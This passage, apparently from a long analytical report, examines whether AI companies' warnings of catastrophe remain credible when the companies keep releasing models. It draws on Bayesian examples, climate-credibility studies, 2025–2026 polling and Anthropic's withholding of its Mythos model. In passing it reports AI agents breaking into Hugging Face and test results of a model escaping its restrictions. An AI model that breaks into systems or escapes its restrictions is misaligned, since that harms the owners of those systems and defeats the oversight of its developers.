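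If a company left out a warning, outsiders would find it hard to tell, because they would have no published warning to compare with its conduct. The best evidence would be an internal risk assessment more alarming than the public one, or an early draft of a safety report that described a danger missing from the final version.

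## Whether a company's conduct makes its warning less believable

Critics often call a company hypocritical when it publishes a warning about a product and then sells the product anyway. This criticism confuses whether the company believes the warning with whether the warning is true. A company can sincerely fear a danger that doesn't exist or warn of a real danger without believing in it.

Shahzeen Attari, who researches how people think about energy, writes in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that after she gave a seminar on energy use, an audience member asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown to the meeting. Attari thought her flight had nothing to do with her findings. She adds that she would take a smoker's advice to quit if the argument held up, because she wouldn't know what circumstances had led to the habit.

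An AI company's warning can be true even if its conduct seems to contradict it, just as tobacco causes cancer even if the doctor who says so smokes. Selling a dangerous product can even bring the harm closer, so the conduct that makes people doubt a warning may also make the warning more urgent.

Attari's audience could look at her data, but a member of the public who hears a chief executive forecast a catastrophe has to take some of it on trust. The executive's belief is then part of the evidence, and conduct can reveal it. Suppose an engineer says a bridge is about to collapse and then drives across it every day. This gives people less reason to avoid the bridge if they have only the engineer's word, but not if they have seen the cracks themselves.

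### What a release reveals about a company's fear

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much a release should matter. In an example with invented numbers, a listener starts out 50% sure that a company fears its technology. A company that is afraid would have an 80% chance of warning the public, and one that isn't would have a 40% chance, perhaps because warnings attract attention. When the company warns, the odds that it is afraid double from 1:1 to 2:1, so the listener becomes 67% sure.

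The company then releases a powerful product, which a company with no fear would always do. If frightened companies would also do this 90% of the time, the odds that the company is afraid fall only from 2:1 to 1.8:1, and the listener is still 64% sure that it is. If frightened companies would do it only 30% of the time, the odds fall to 0.6:1, or 38%, which is lower than before the company said anything.

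The same method gives the listener's belief about a company that releases the product without any warning.

| How often a frightened company would release | Chance the company is afraid, if it warned and released | Chance the company is afraid, if it released in silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 30% | 38% | 9% |

If frightened companies would release a product half the time, the release exactly cancels the warning as evidence of fear. But in every row, the company that warned is more likely to be afraid than the one that kept quiet. A listener who thinks the company that warned fears AI less than its silent competitors must believe that unafraid companies are more likely to warn than frightened ones. Only an extreme form of the theory that warnings are marketing implies this.

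Most of the dispute over whether AI companies' warnings are sincere is about how often a company that feared AI's risks would have released the same products. People who accuse the companies of hypocrisy and people who defend them can disagree about this even when they agree about every release.

The listener must also judge how strongly a company's fear of a danger suggests that the danger is real. Suppose companies fear a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, and the listener starts out 50% sure that it is real. If a release cuts the listener's belief that the company is afraid from 67% to 38%, their belief that the danger is real falls only from 53% to 48%. If companies are much better judges, and fear 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, their belief that the danger is real falls from 63% to 40%. A release should therefore matter more to people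 who get their opinion of the danger from the companies than to people who have studied other evidence.

### Would a frightened company build it anyway?

The main argument for the higher number is that rivals would build AI anyway. If one company stopped, its customers and engineers would go elsewhere, the technology would arrive almost as soon, and the people most worried about it would have no say in how it was built. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it stays out of the race and 9% if it takes part. Its fear of catastrophe is then a reason to build AI, and a 9% chance is still frightening enough to be a reason to warn everyone.

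This argument depends on a small difference between the chance of catastrophe if a company takes part and the chance if it stays out, and nobody can measure either. A company's releases may push its rivals to hurry, which Amodei partly concedes when he writes that being ahead speeds up the field. If taking part raises the chance of catastrophe to 11%, a company that understood this and cared would leave. But the company has to make that estimate itself, and a great deal of money depends on the answer. Since each company gives its rivals an excuse to continue, one that believed the danger was real should be seeking a way for all of them to stop, such as a binding law or an agreement with its competitors.

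A company with no fear of AI can make the same race argument. If listeners accept the argument completely, they should expect frightened and unafraid companies alike to release their products, so a release is not evidence for or against a company's sincerity. Listeners would have to look at conduct on which the two kinds of company differ. For instance, a frightened company would want its rivals to copy its safety methods and would give them away, while a company that cared only about winning would keep any that gave it an advantage.

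The argument also applies better to some releases than to others. A company needs revenue to keep competing, so it has to sell something. But when it releases a model that can do things no competitor's model can, nobody else was about to release the same thing. To defend such a release, the company has to argue that competitors would soon have caught up, and that it would have lost influence it needed by waiting for them.

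Some people reject the race argument on moral grounds, as they would reject a getaway driver's excuse that the gang would have found someone else. That objection is about whether the company is to blame, and a company can be wrong to build AI and still be afraid of it.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners can also ask whether a warning harms the company that gives it. When a carmaker announces that its brakes are faulty, few people suspect that it is trying to sell more cars. Young and de-Wit (2025) formalize this intuition in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*. In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth and an impartial amateur guesses at random. A fully biased source ignores the truth and says whatever suits its side.

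Suppose a listener is 50% sure of a claim and thinks its source is equally likely to be biased or to be an expert who is always right. If the claim suits the source, hearing it raises the listener's belief to 67%, because a biased source would make the claim whether or not it was true. If the claim hurts the source, the listener's belief rises to 100%, because a biased source would never make it. Real sources don't fit these two types so neatly, but the model explains an old finding in psychology that people are more persuasive when they argue against the position others expect them to take.

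Young and de‐Wit tested the model on 145 British participants, who read conversations in which one character, James, told another, Anne, that someone had called a new government policy beneficial or damaging. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supported the government, opposed it or was neutral. Participants then estimated how confident Anne should be that the policy was good. Their average answers were all within 10 percentage points of the model's predictions. However, participants were reasoning on Anne's behalf about an imaginary country, and people may be less fair-minded about a real company they already dislike.

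Young and de‐Wit note that people may sincerely hold slanted beliefs because of the information they rely on or how they reason about it, so a source can be biased without lying. This weakens the defense of AI companies that try to prove their sincerity. Their employees may honestly believe that the world needs them to win the race, but that belief is easier to hold when their salaries and shares depend on it. The same would apply to the companies' assurances, since a developer can sincerely but wrongly conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

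### Do warnings help the companies that give them?

AI companies' warnings deserve extra belief if they hurt the companies, but critics have argued since the extinction statement of May 2023 that they help them. That week, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), who called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted regulators from harms that AI was already causing, such as worker exploitation and data theft. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to someone shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing, but he also told the magazine that most of them meant well, which suggests that a critic can think a warning is both sincere and convenient.

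In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 to plan their response to evidence that smoking was harmful. The cigarette makers asked for more research, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always minimized the risk of a catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a new approach, talking about future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control their creations. The result would be *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

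As evidence, Kayser-Bril points to the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act in 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril also notes that Elon Musk and other executives who signed the letter calling for a six-month pause did not pause.

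This sequence of events fits the theory but doesn't establish it. Governments had other reasons to be lenient with AI companies, including fear of falling behind the United States and China. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. People can also worry about future risks without neglecting present ones. Popular Science also quoted Hendrycks, who organized the extinction statement, as saying that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

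The comparison with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies with dangerous products normally deny the danger, it is unusual for a company to admit it, and one possible explanation is that the company is telling the truth.

Defenders of the companies add that most of the technology industry plays the danger down. They argue that if talk of extinction were good for business, the largest firms would have joined in. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. That November, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had earlier called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Altman, by contrast, had no AI product to advertise when he wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that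 superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

This reply is strong against the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but weaker against the claim that particular companies benefit from it. Microsoft and Nvidia already had huge businesses and mostly wanted customers to feel comfortable, whereas a young company that needed billions from investors may have gained from sounding as though it was building the most powerful technology in history. Altman also changed his tone. By late 2023, when OpenAI was famous, he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. That suggests frightening talk had become a liability for OpenAI, in which case its later warnings deserve more belief, but it also suggests that Altman may adjust what he says to suit his interests.

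There are signs that the warnings now hurt the companies that issue them. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* observes that AI founders spent years telling people AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed it. After someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026). A company that relied on public fear for its business would have little reason to complain about people who spread it, though it might still want to control the message.

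So it isn't obvious whether warnings help or hurt the company that issues them, and the answer probably varies by warning. In the example based on Young and de‐Wit's model, a listener who thinks the two are equally likely should be 75% sure that the warning is true, compared with 67% for a convenient claim and 100% for a damaging one. A vague remark that AI could end the world does the company little harm and makes its product sound impressive. Test results that show a specific model escaping its restrictions are harder to explain as advertising, because customers have to worry about running that model on their own computers.

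### Climate researchers who waste energy

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether people find an AI company's warning of catastrophe less believable when they learn that the company sells the product it warns about. The closest equivalent is research on climate scientists who use a lot of energy themselves. In two large online surveys, Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that Americans were more likely to follow a scientist's advice about saving energy if the scientist had a small carbon footprint, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016).

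Participants imagined going to a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised them to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transportation. The story then had one of 18 endings. In one, the researcher had a large house with high energy bills and no efficient appliances. In another, he had a modest house and had switched to a green energy provider. Participants rated his credibility by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements, which produced a score from −1 to 1. In the version where an audience member asked about his home, his average score was 0.55 if he used little energy there and 0.00 if he used a lot.

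*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) repeated this with 3,646 Americans and got similar scores, 0.51 and 0.07. This time the researcher also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When he used a lot of energy at home, support for most of the policies fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, fell by only 0.07 points, which may have been due to chance.

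The researcher's conduct thus did far more damage to his own credibility than to his cause. Some of the damage to his credibility was almost automatic, because two of the six statements were that his behavior was consistent with his advice and that he was sincere. A participant who had just read about his big house would mark him down for inconsistency even if they believed the whole talk. None of the six statements was about whether climate change was real. The survey asked that separately, but Attari and colleagues used the answers to account for differences between participants and did not analyze whether the researcher's conduct had changed those answers.

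Participants in the 2016 surveys were more bothered by the researcher's home than by his flights, even though flying usually adds more to a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that people may excuse flying because they see it as part of the job. AI companies ask to be excused for the same reason when they say they have to build advanced models to make them safe. If the comparison holds, people will forgive conduct they accept as necessary for that work and object to conduct that looks optional.

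Another experiment, with 1,772 participants, tested whether a researcher could regain credibility by cutting his own energy use. Some participants read that he still flew all over the world or still wasted energy at home. Others read that he had partly reformed, for instance by flying only twice a year to give talks, or by fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat. A third group read that he had reformed completely, for instance by giving up flying. When he hadn't reformed, participants rated his credibility about as low as that of a researcher with a large footprint in the earlier study. Partial and complete reform both restored it to about the level of a researcher with a small footprint.

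This is encouraging for a company that has lost credibility, but the researcher reformed the same behavior he had warned about. An AI company would likewise have to change how it builds or releases models, and a donation to a university might not count. Attari and colleagues didn't measure whether the effects lasted, and their participants read about an invented researcher who had no competitors and earned nothing from his emissions.

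*Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) compared the credibility of experts and ordinary people. It analyzed responses from 2,204 Americans who read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist or a neighbor, who encouraged them to buy renewable energy. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scientist's credibility was 0.56 if she lived fairly sustainably and 0.18 if she didn't, while the neighbor's was 0.59 if she did and 0.31 if she didn't. AI companies present themselves as experts, so they should expect to lose more credibility than ordinary people would when their conduct contradicts their warnings.

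Branner described her habits openly, saying for example that she had thought about avoiding flights but hadn't tried to. Her candor did not make her as credible as someone who followed her own advice. But participants found her no more credible when she ate no meat or cheese and never flew than when she had merely cut back. An AI company might similarly gain as much credibility from moderate, visible restraint as from a much larger sacrifice, though a company's main product is very different from a scientist's diet.

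Sparkman and Attari also describe how conduct can weaken the warning itself. People in a room filling with smoke tend to assume there is no emergency if nobody else reacts, and an advocate who takes no action may give the same impression. A company that announces a possible catastrophe and then holds a cheerful product launch could reassure people without saying anything false. Sparkman and Attari did not test this idea separately. They asked participants whether Branner's information was true, but their results combine that answer with six others.

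An AI company's penalty could be larger than these researchers' because a leading developer creates a good part of the danger it describes and makes money from doing so, while one scientist's house adds almost nothing to global warming. It could also be smaller, because the scientist was asking the audience to give things up, while AI companies mostly ask governments to act. The results for policy support, which showed small effects, may therefore be a better guide than those for personal advice.

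### Warnings that seem not to come true

A company can act in line with its warning and still lose credibility if nothing bad happens. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

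When OpenAI held back GPT-2, its conduct matched its warning, but critics still accused it of hype. OpenAI had no commercial language model to sell at the time, so it gave up little by withholding GPT-2, and a company that only wanted attention could have done the same. GPT-2 soon looked primitive, and skeptics have cited the episode as a reason to doubt later warnings.

Unlike a gap between a company's words and conduct, a false alarm casts doubt on the company's judgment rather than its sincerity. Listeners might reasonably conclude from OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 that the company was bad at predicting what its models would do, but not that it was lying. But the warning may have been early rather than wrong, because machine-written spam and fake articles did become common once better models arrived. A successful precaution also looks like a false alarm, because the predicted harm doesn't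 happen in either case.

Years without a disaster weaken a warning more slowly than people tend to think. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is right about a 10% annual risk of disaster, and a 50% chance that there is no risk. After one year without a disaster, they should still be 47% sure the company is right, and after five years, 37%. If the company had said that disaster was certain within a year, one year without a disaster would have refuted it. Companies that want to stay credible therefore have good reason to state probabilities and dates, even though precise forecasts are easier to mock.

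Research on natural disasters is mixed on how people respond to false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied two hurricanes in 1996 that led to evacuation orders in South Carolina and then came ashore farther north. They found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether residents left for the second hurricane. Those residents knew what a hurricane could do, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people have less reason to believe another AI warning from a forecaster who has already been wrong.

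A surprising warning can also make the speaker less credible before anyone knows whether it is true. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which people thought a source less reliable after it made an unexpected claim. They also became less confident in a claim after hearing it from an unreliable source. If people react to AI companies this way, a warning of extinction from a distrusted company could leave listeners less worried than if the company had said nothing.

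In 2026, the research firm Engagious tested arguments about AI risk on groups of liberal and conservative Americans. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings about the danger no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

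Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for instance by acknowledging in the August version that the risks sounded like science fiction. Warnings about extinction may also be hard to make persuasive, no matter who gives them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. So the executives' conduct may not have been what put the conservatives off in July. Still, the Hugging Face story had an advantage over any executive's forecast, because participants could believe it without deciding whether anyone at OpenAI was sincere.

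## What surveys show about trust in AI companies and their warnings

Pollsters often ask Americans how much they fear AI and how much they trust AI companies, but rarely whether they believe a particular company's warning. Readers have to infer what the public thinks of the warnings by comparing answers to the first two questions.

### Trust in the companies

In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which covers its survey series with Bentley University. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Overall trust was somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, so some people were probably thinking of a bank or an insurer rather than an AI developer such as OpenAI.

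*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 59% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The overall share was the same in 2024, but it has since fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

AI companies did worse when the question was whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make these decisions, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). The result is more believable because it reflects badly on Anthropic, which paid for the survey, although Anthropic also linked the findings to regulations it was proposing.

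Most young Americans don't trust leading AI executives either. In August 2026, The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) described a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three quarters said they didn't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% for Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei is known for his warnings, which may have made him less trusted, but people may also say they don't trust him because they have barely heard of him. Only 6% of the adults in Pew's survey used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, while 44% used ChatGPT.

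Nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm from AI, according to a September poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). This is better evidence about trust in the companies' assurances than about trust in their warnings, because someone who thinks the precautions are too weak is unlikely to believe a new model is safe enough.

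People also have mixed views of what the companies want. In May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage the use of AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks simpler. Given these majorities, many people must think the companies have both selfish and helpful motives.

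### Whom people would rather rely on

Many people also doubt that politicians would handle AI well. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The trust results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) cover the political parties rather than the companies. Some 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

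Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey for the Future of Life Institute on whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The survey covered 2,000 adults and ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, and this rose to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

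The same survey tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers, while 26% of the highest scorers trusted no one. However, people who described themselves as experts or who used AI every day were more open to letting companies guide its development. The institute's campaigning could have biased its survey, but Anthropic's much larger survey also found that people preferred independent experts to companies.

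### Believing the danger and distrusting the company

Most Americans agree with at least part of the companies' warnings. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released a few days later on 30 September, reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

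Survey answers about AI depend on how pollsters word their questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. People can also be concerned about extinction without believing it will happen. When Anthropic's survey gave people a list of 20 possible harms, 64% worried about job losses, and more people worried about terrorism and about surveillance than about AI "going rogue".

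So a large part of the public takes the danger seriously and doesn't trust the companies to handle it. This doesn't prove that people believe the companies' warnings, because their concern may come from elsewhere. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he mentioned the film *Terminator*.

Fear of AI has sometimes risen along with distrust of businesses, but not always. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, while trust in businesses fell by four points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. However, the share who thought businesses weren't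 open enough about their use of AI was 76%, about the same as the year before.

The most direct evidence on whether people trust someone who has warned about AI risks is about Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words*, published in May 2026, surveyed 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April using open-ended questions. The pollsters read out Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" Respondents answered aloud, and the pollsters transcribed and categorized their answers.

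Musk's warnings persuaded many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it. A sizable minority did trust him, and thought his intelligence and record made him better qualified than most people.

This illustrates how people can accept a warning and reject the person giving it, but it doesn't show that they distrusted Musk because of the contradiction. Musk is divisive, and people's opinions about his owning Grok had more to do with him than with the product. Respondents to the same survey were also told that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. If they heard this before the question about trust, as the order of the published results suggests, it would have given them another reason to distrust him.

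Respondents were more favorable toward a company that had refused some uses of its AI. The pollsters told them that Anthropic had not let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted it and hired OpenAI. Supporters of both parties praised Anthropic, and some people counted the blacklisting in its favor. The question left out the arguments of Anthropic's critics, but the answers suggest that people notice when a company loses business over a principle.

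### Distrust and support for slowing AI down

When a company asks for regulation, the public might support it more if they trust the company less. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run from May to July 2023. They measured trust in AI companies by asking people how much they trusted the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety before profit, and whether creators could control every version of an AI.

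People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. After the researchers adjusted for age, politics, trust in government and other characteristics, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers vary) were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support for a slowdown. That difference shrank to 0.14 when the researchers also adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was. The link between trust in the companies and opposition to outright bans on advanced AI was weaker, and it disappeared after adjustment for perceived danger.

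Perceived danger was a much stronger predictor. Each additional standard deviation of perceived danger was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more support for bans. People who saw more danger also tended to trust the companies less, with a correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

If a warning makes people more afraid and less trusting, both changes could increase support for the rules the company says it wants. A company that cares mainly about getting those rules should then mind losing trust less than one that cares mainly about customers. But the survey data were all collected at one time, so they can't show that losing trust makes anyone favor regulation. Instead, people who dislike regulation in general may be more inclined to trust businesses.

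Distrust of government could work against this. In the same analysis, people with more faith in the government's ability to regulate AI were more supportive of slowing it down. Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in that ability rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Someone who distrusts both the company and the regulator may believe the warning and still see little point in a new law.

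### Why the trends can't identify hypocrisy

The companies' broken promises can't have been the only influence on trust. In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses improved for two years before it fell in 2026. During those two years, the companies were already warning of catastrophe while releasing stronger models, and OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team. This inconsistency may still have kept trust from rising further.

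People had also become more worried about work. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected this rose by 13 points in a year, and trust in businesses fell most in the same age group. Young adults who can't find entry-level jobs have a reason to resent AI companies even if the companies' leaders have never contradicted themselves.

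Data centers are another source of resentment. In a Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans said they would oppose one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. According to Ortutay and Sanders, data centers had become prominent in major midterm races by the autumn, just as company leaders were calling for a slowdown. AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face that year. A September poll measures the combined reaction to these developments.

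Politics also affects trust in the companies. Pew found that distrust rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, which is hard to explain by the companies' conduct alone, since both groups saw the same companies make the same promises. Democrats and Republicans may have noticed different contradictions, as research on political loyalty and hypocrisy would predict, or they may have adopted their parties' views.

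Even if the warnings did lower trust, the reason may be that frightening messages put people off, rather than that the companies seem hypocritical. In March 2026, Axios reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. A company that warned of disaster and then shut down might also become less popular, because people tend to dislike whoever created the danger.

All the figures above are American. Comparing countries could separate some of these causes, because the companies publish the same warnings everywhere while job markets and data center construction differ. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported in August that surveys on both sides of the Atlantic showed distrust of AI extending to the executives who promote it. If distrust is just as strong in European towns with no data centers nearby, data centers can't fully explain it,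 but that wouldn't establish hypocrisy as the explanation.

### An experiment on false claims about AI

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to read about different companies, but no published experiment seems to have varied both an AI company's warning and its conduct. The closest one about AI, *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025), tested how people react when a company lies about whether it uses AI.

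The 401 American participants imagined buying a policy from a fictional health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then imagined falling ill and receiving a smaller payment than they expected. Finally, they learned whether the insurer had used AI to calculate the payment. The table shows their average opinion of the insurer on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

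| What the insurer did | Claimed to use AI | Claimed not to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| Did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared insurers that had made the same claim about using AI, truthfully or falsely. An insurer that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower than one whose denial was true, a large difference, while false and true boasts of using AI scored about the same. Participants' feelings of betrayal and willingness to renew the policy followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, but suspect something sinister when a company hides it.

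The result looks different when comparing insurers that behaved the same way. Among those that used AI, the one that denied it scored only 0.37 points lower than the one that admitted it. Among those that didn't use AI, the one that claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. The only insurer with a clearly better score was the one that neither used AI nor claimed to, so participants may mainly have disliked any link between AI and their health insurance. The experiment shows that it matters whether a company's claims match its actions, but it doesn't establish which lie people punish more.

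The study's relevance to AI developers is limited because the insurer's claim was either true or false, whereas a developer that warns about a model and then releases it may have told the truth both times. If the researchers' interpretation is right and applies to AI developers, the public would forgive a company more readily for exaggerating a danger than for concealing it. A company worried about its image would then have less reason to keep quiet about a danger if it thought somebody might find out.

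### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could test the effect of hypocrisy with four versions of a story about an invented AI developer. In every version, an independent laboratory reports that the developer's new model can break into well-protected computer systems. The developer either warns the public or makes no comment, and then either sells the model widely or holds it back. Because the evidence comes from the laboratory, participants learn the same amount about the danger whether or not the developer gives a warning.

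Researchers need the silent company, which gave no warning, to tell whether people objected to the contradiction or just to the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in the silent company is 50 out of 100 if it holds the model back and 45 if it sells it, and that trust in the company that gave the warning is 60 if it holds the model back and 40 if it sells it. Selling the model lowers trust in the silent company by 5 points and in the other company by 20, so the contradiction accounts for the extra 15.

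Researchers would need to ask about several things separately:

- how much damage the model could do in the hands of criminals
- whether the company believes its model is dangerous
- whether the company is hypocritical
- whether participants trust the company to handle the risk
- whether they would believe its assurance that its next model is safe
- whether they want the government to inspect such models

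The first question is about the model's abilities because releasing the model makes harm more likely. If researchers asked only about the chance of a disaster, the release might raise people's estimates even as it made the warning less convincing. If the contradiction lowered trust in the company but did not change answers to the first question, the company would have lost trust without weakening its warning.

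Some participants would read about the release before the warning, to test the effect of order. Researchers could question half of the participants after each event, to see when their opinions changed, and the other half only at the end, in case answering early questions influenced later answers. They should also ask everyone about AI, jobs, data centers and politics a week beforehand, among unrelated questions, to check whether people who already resented the industry reacted more strongly.

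Two additions would help explain the results. In one, the company says it is selling the model because a rival is about to release something similar. If this excuse restores trust, people were objecting to the motive they had assumed. In the other, a university scientist with nothing to sell gives the same warning, which would show how much less people believe it when it comes from a company.

The experiment would need about 800 people in each of its four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of trust of 0.2 standard deviations. The insurance experiment had about 100 per group. Researchers should also question the participants again a month later, since an opinion formed from a short story may not last.

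An invented company can't reproduce years of warnings and releases, so researchers should also study real ones. They could survey a fresh random sample of people every day for two weeks around a major release, asking about the company that made it and a rival that released nothing. If trust fell suddenly for a company that had released a model it had warned about, but not for its rival, job prospects and electricity bills would be unlikely explanations because they change little in two weeks. Researchers would have to repeat the survey when a company released a comparable model without a warning, to tell whether the contradiction or the release itself had lowered trust.

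## Anthropic's warnings and restraint in 2026

Within ten months in 2026, Anthropic held back a model, called for a way to slow AI down, released stronger models, sold shares to the public and then delayed its next training run. In February, it had dropped its old promise to pause and first had a model that it decided not to sell widely.

### Holding back Mythos

The model belonged to a new class called Mythos, which Anthropic would not release widely until it had stronger safeguards against hackers. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use it, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

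By waiting, Anthropic gave up about four months of sales to the general market. Amodei later wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic's lead in this skill lasted roughly eight months, and it kept Mythos off the general market for half of that time. The delay gave Anthropic time to build safeguards, and gave Amodei an example to cite when people accused the company of putting profit first.

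This was the closest Anthropic came that year to a *costly signal*, an act too expensive for an insincere company to imitate. But a company with no fear of catastrophe might also hold back a powerful hacking tool, since a customer who used it for a major attack could bring lawsuits and new laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

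### A call for brakes before a share sale

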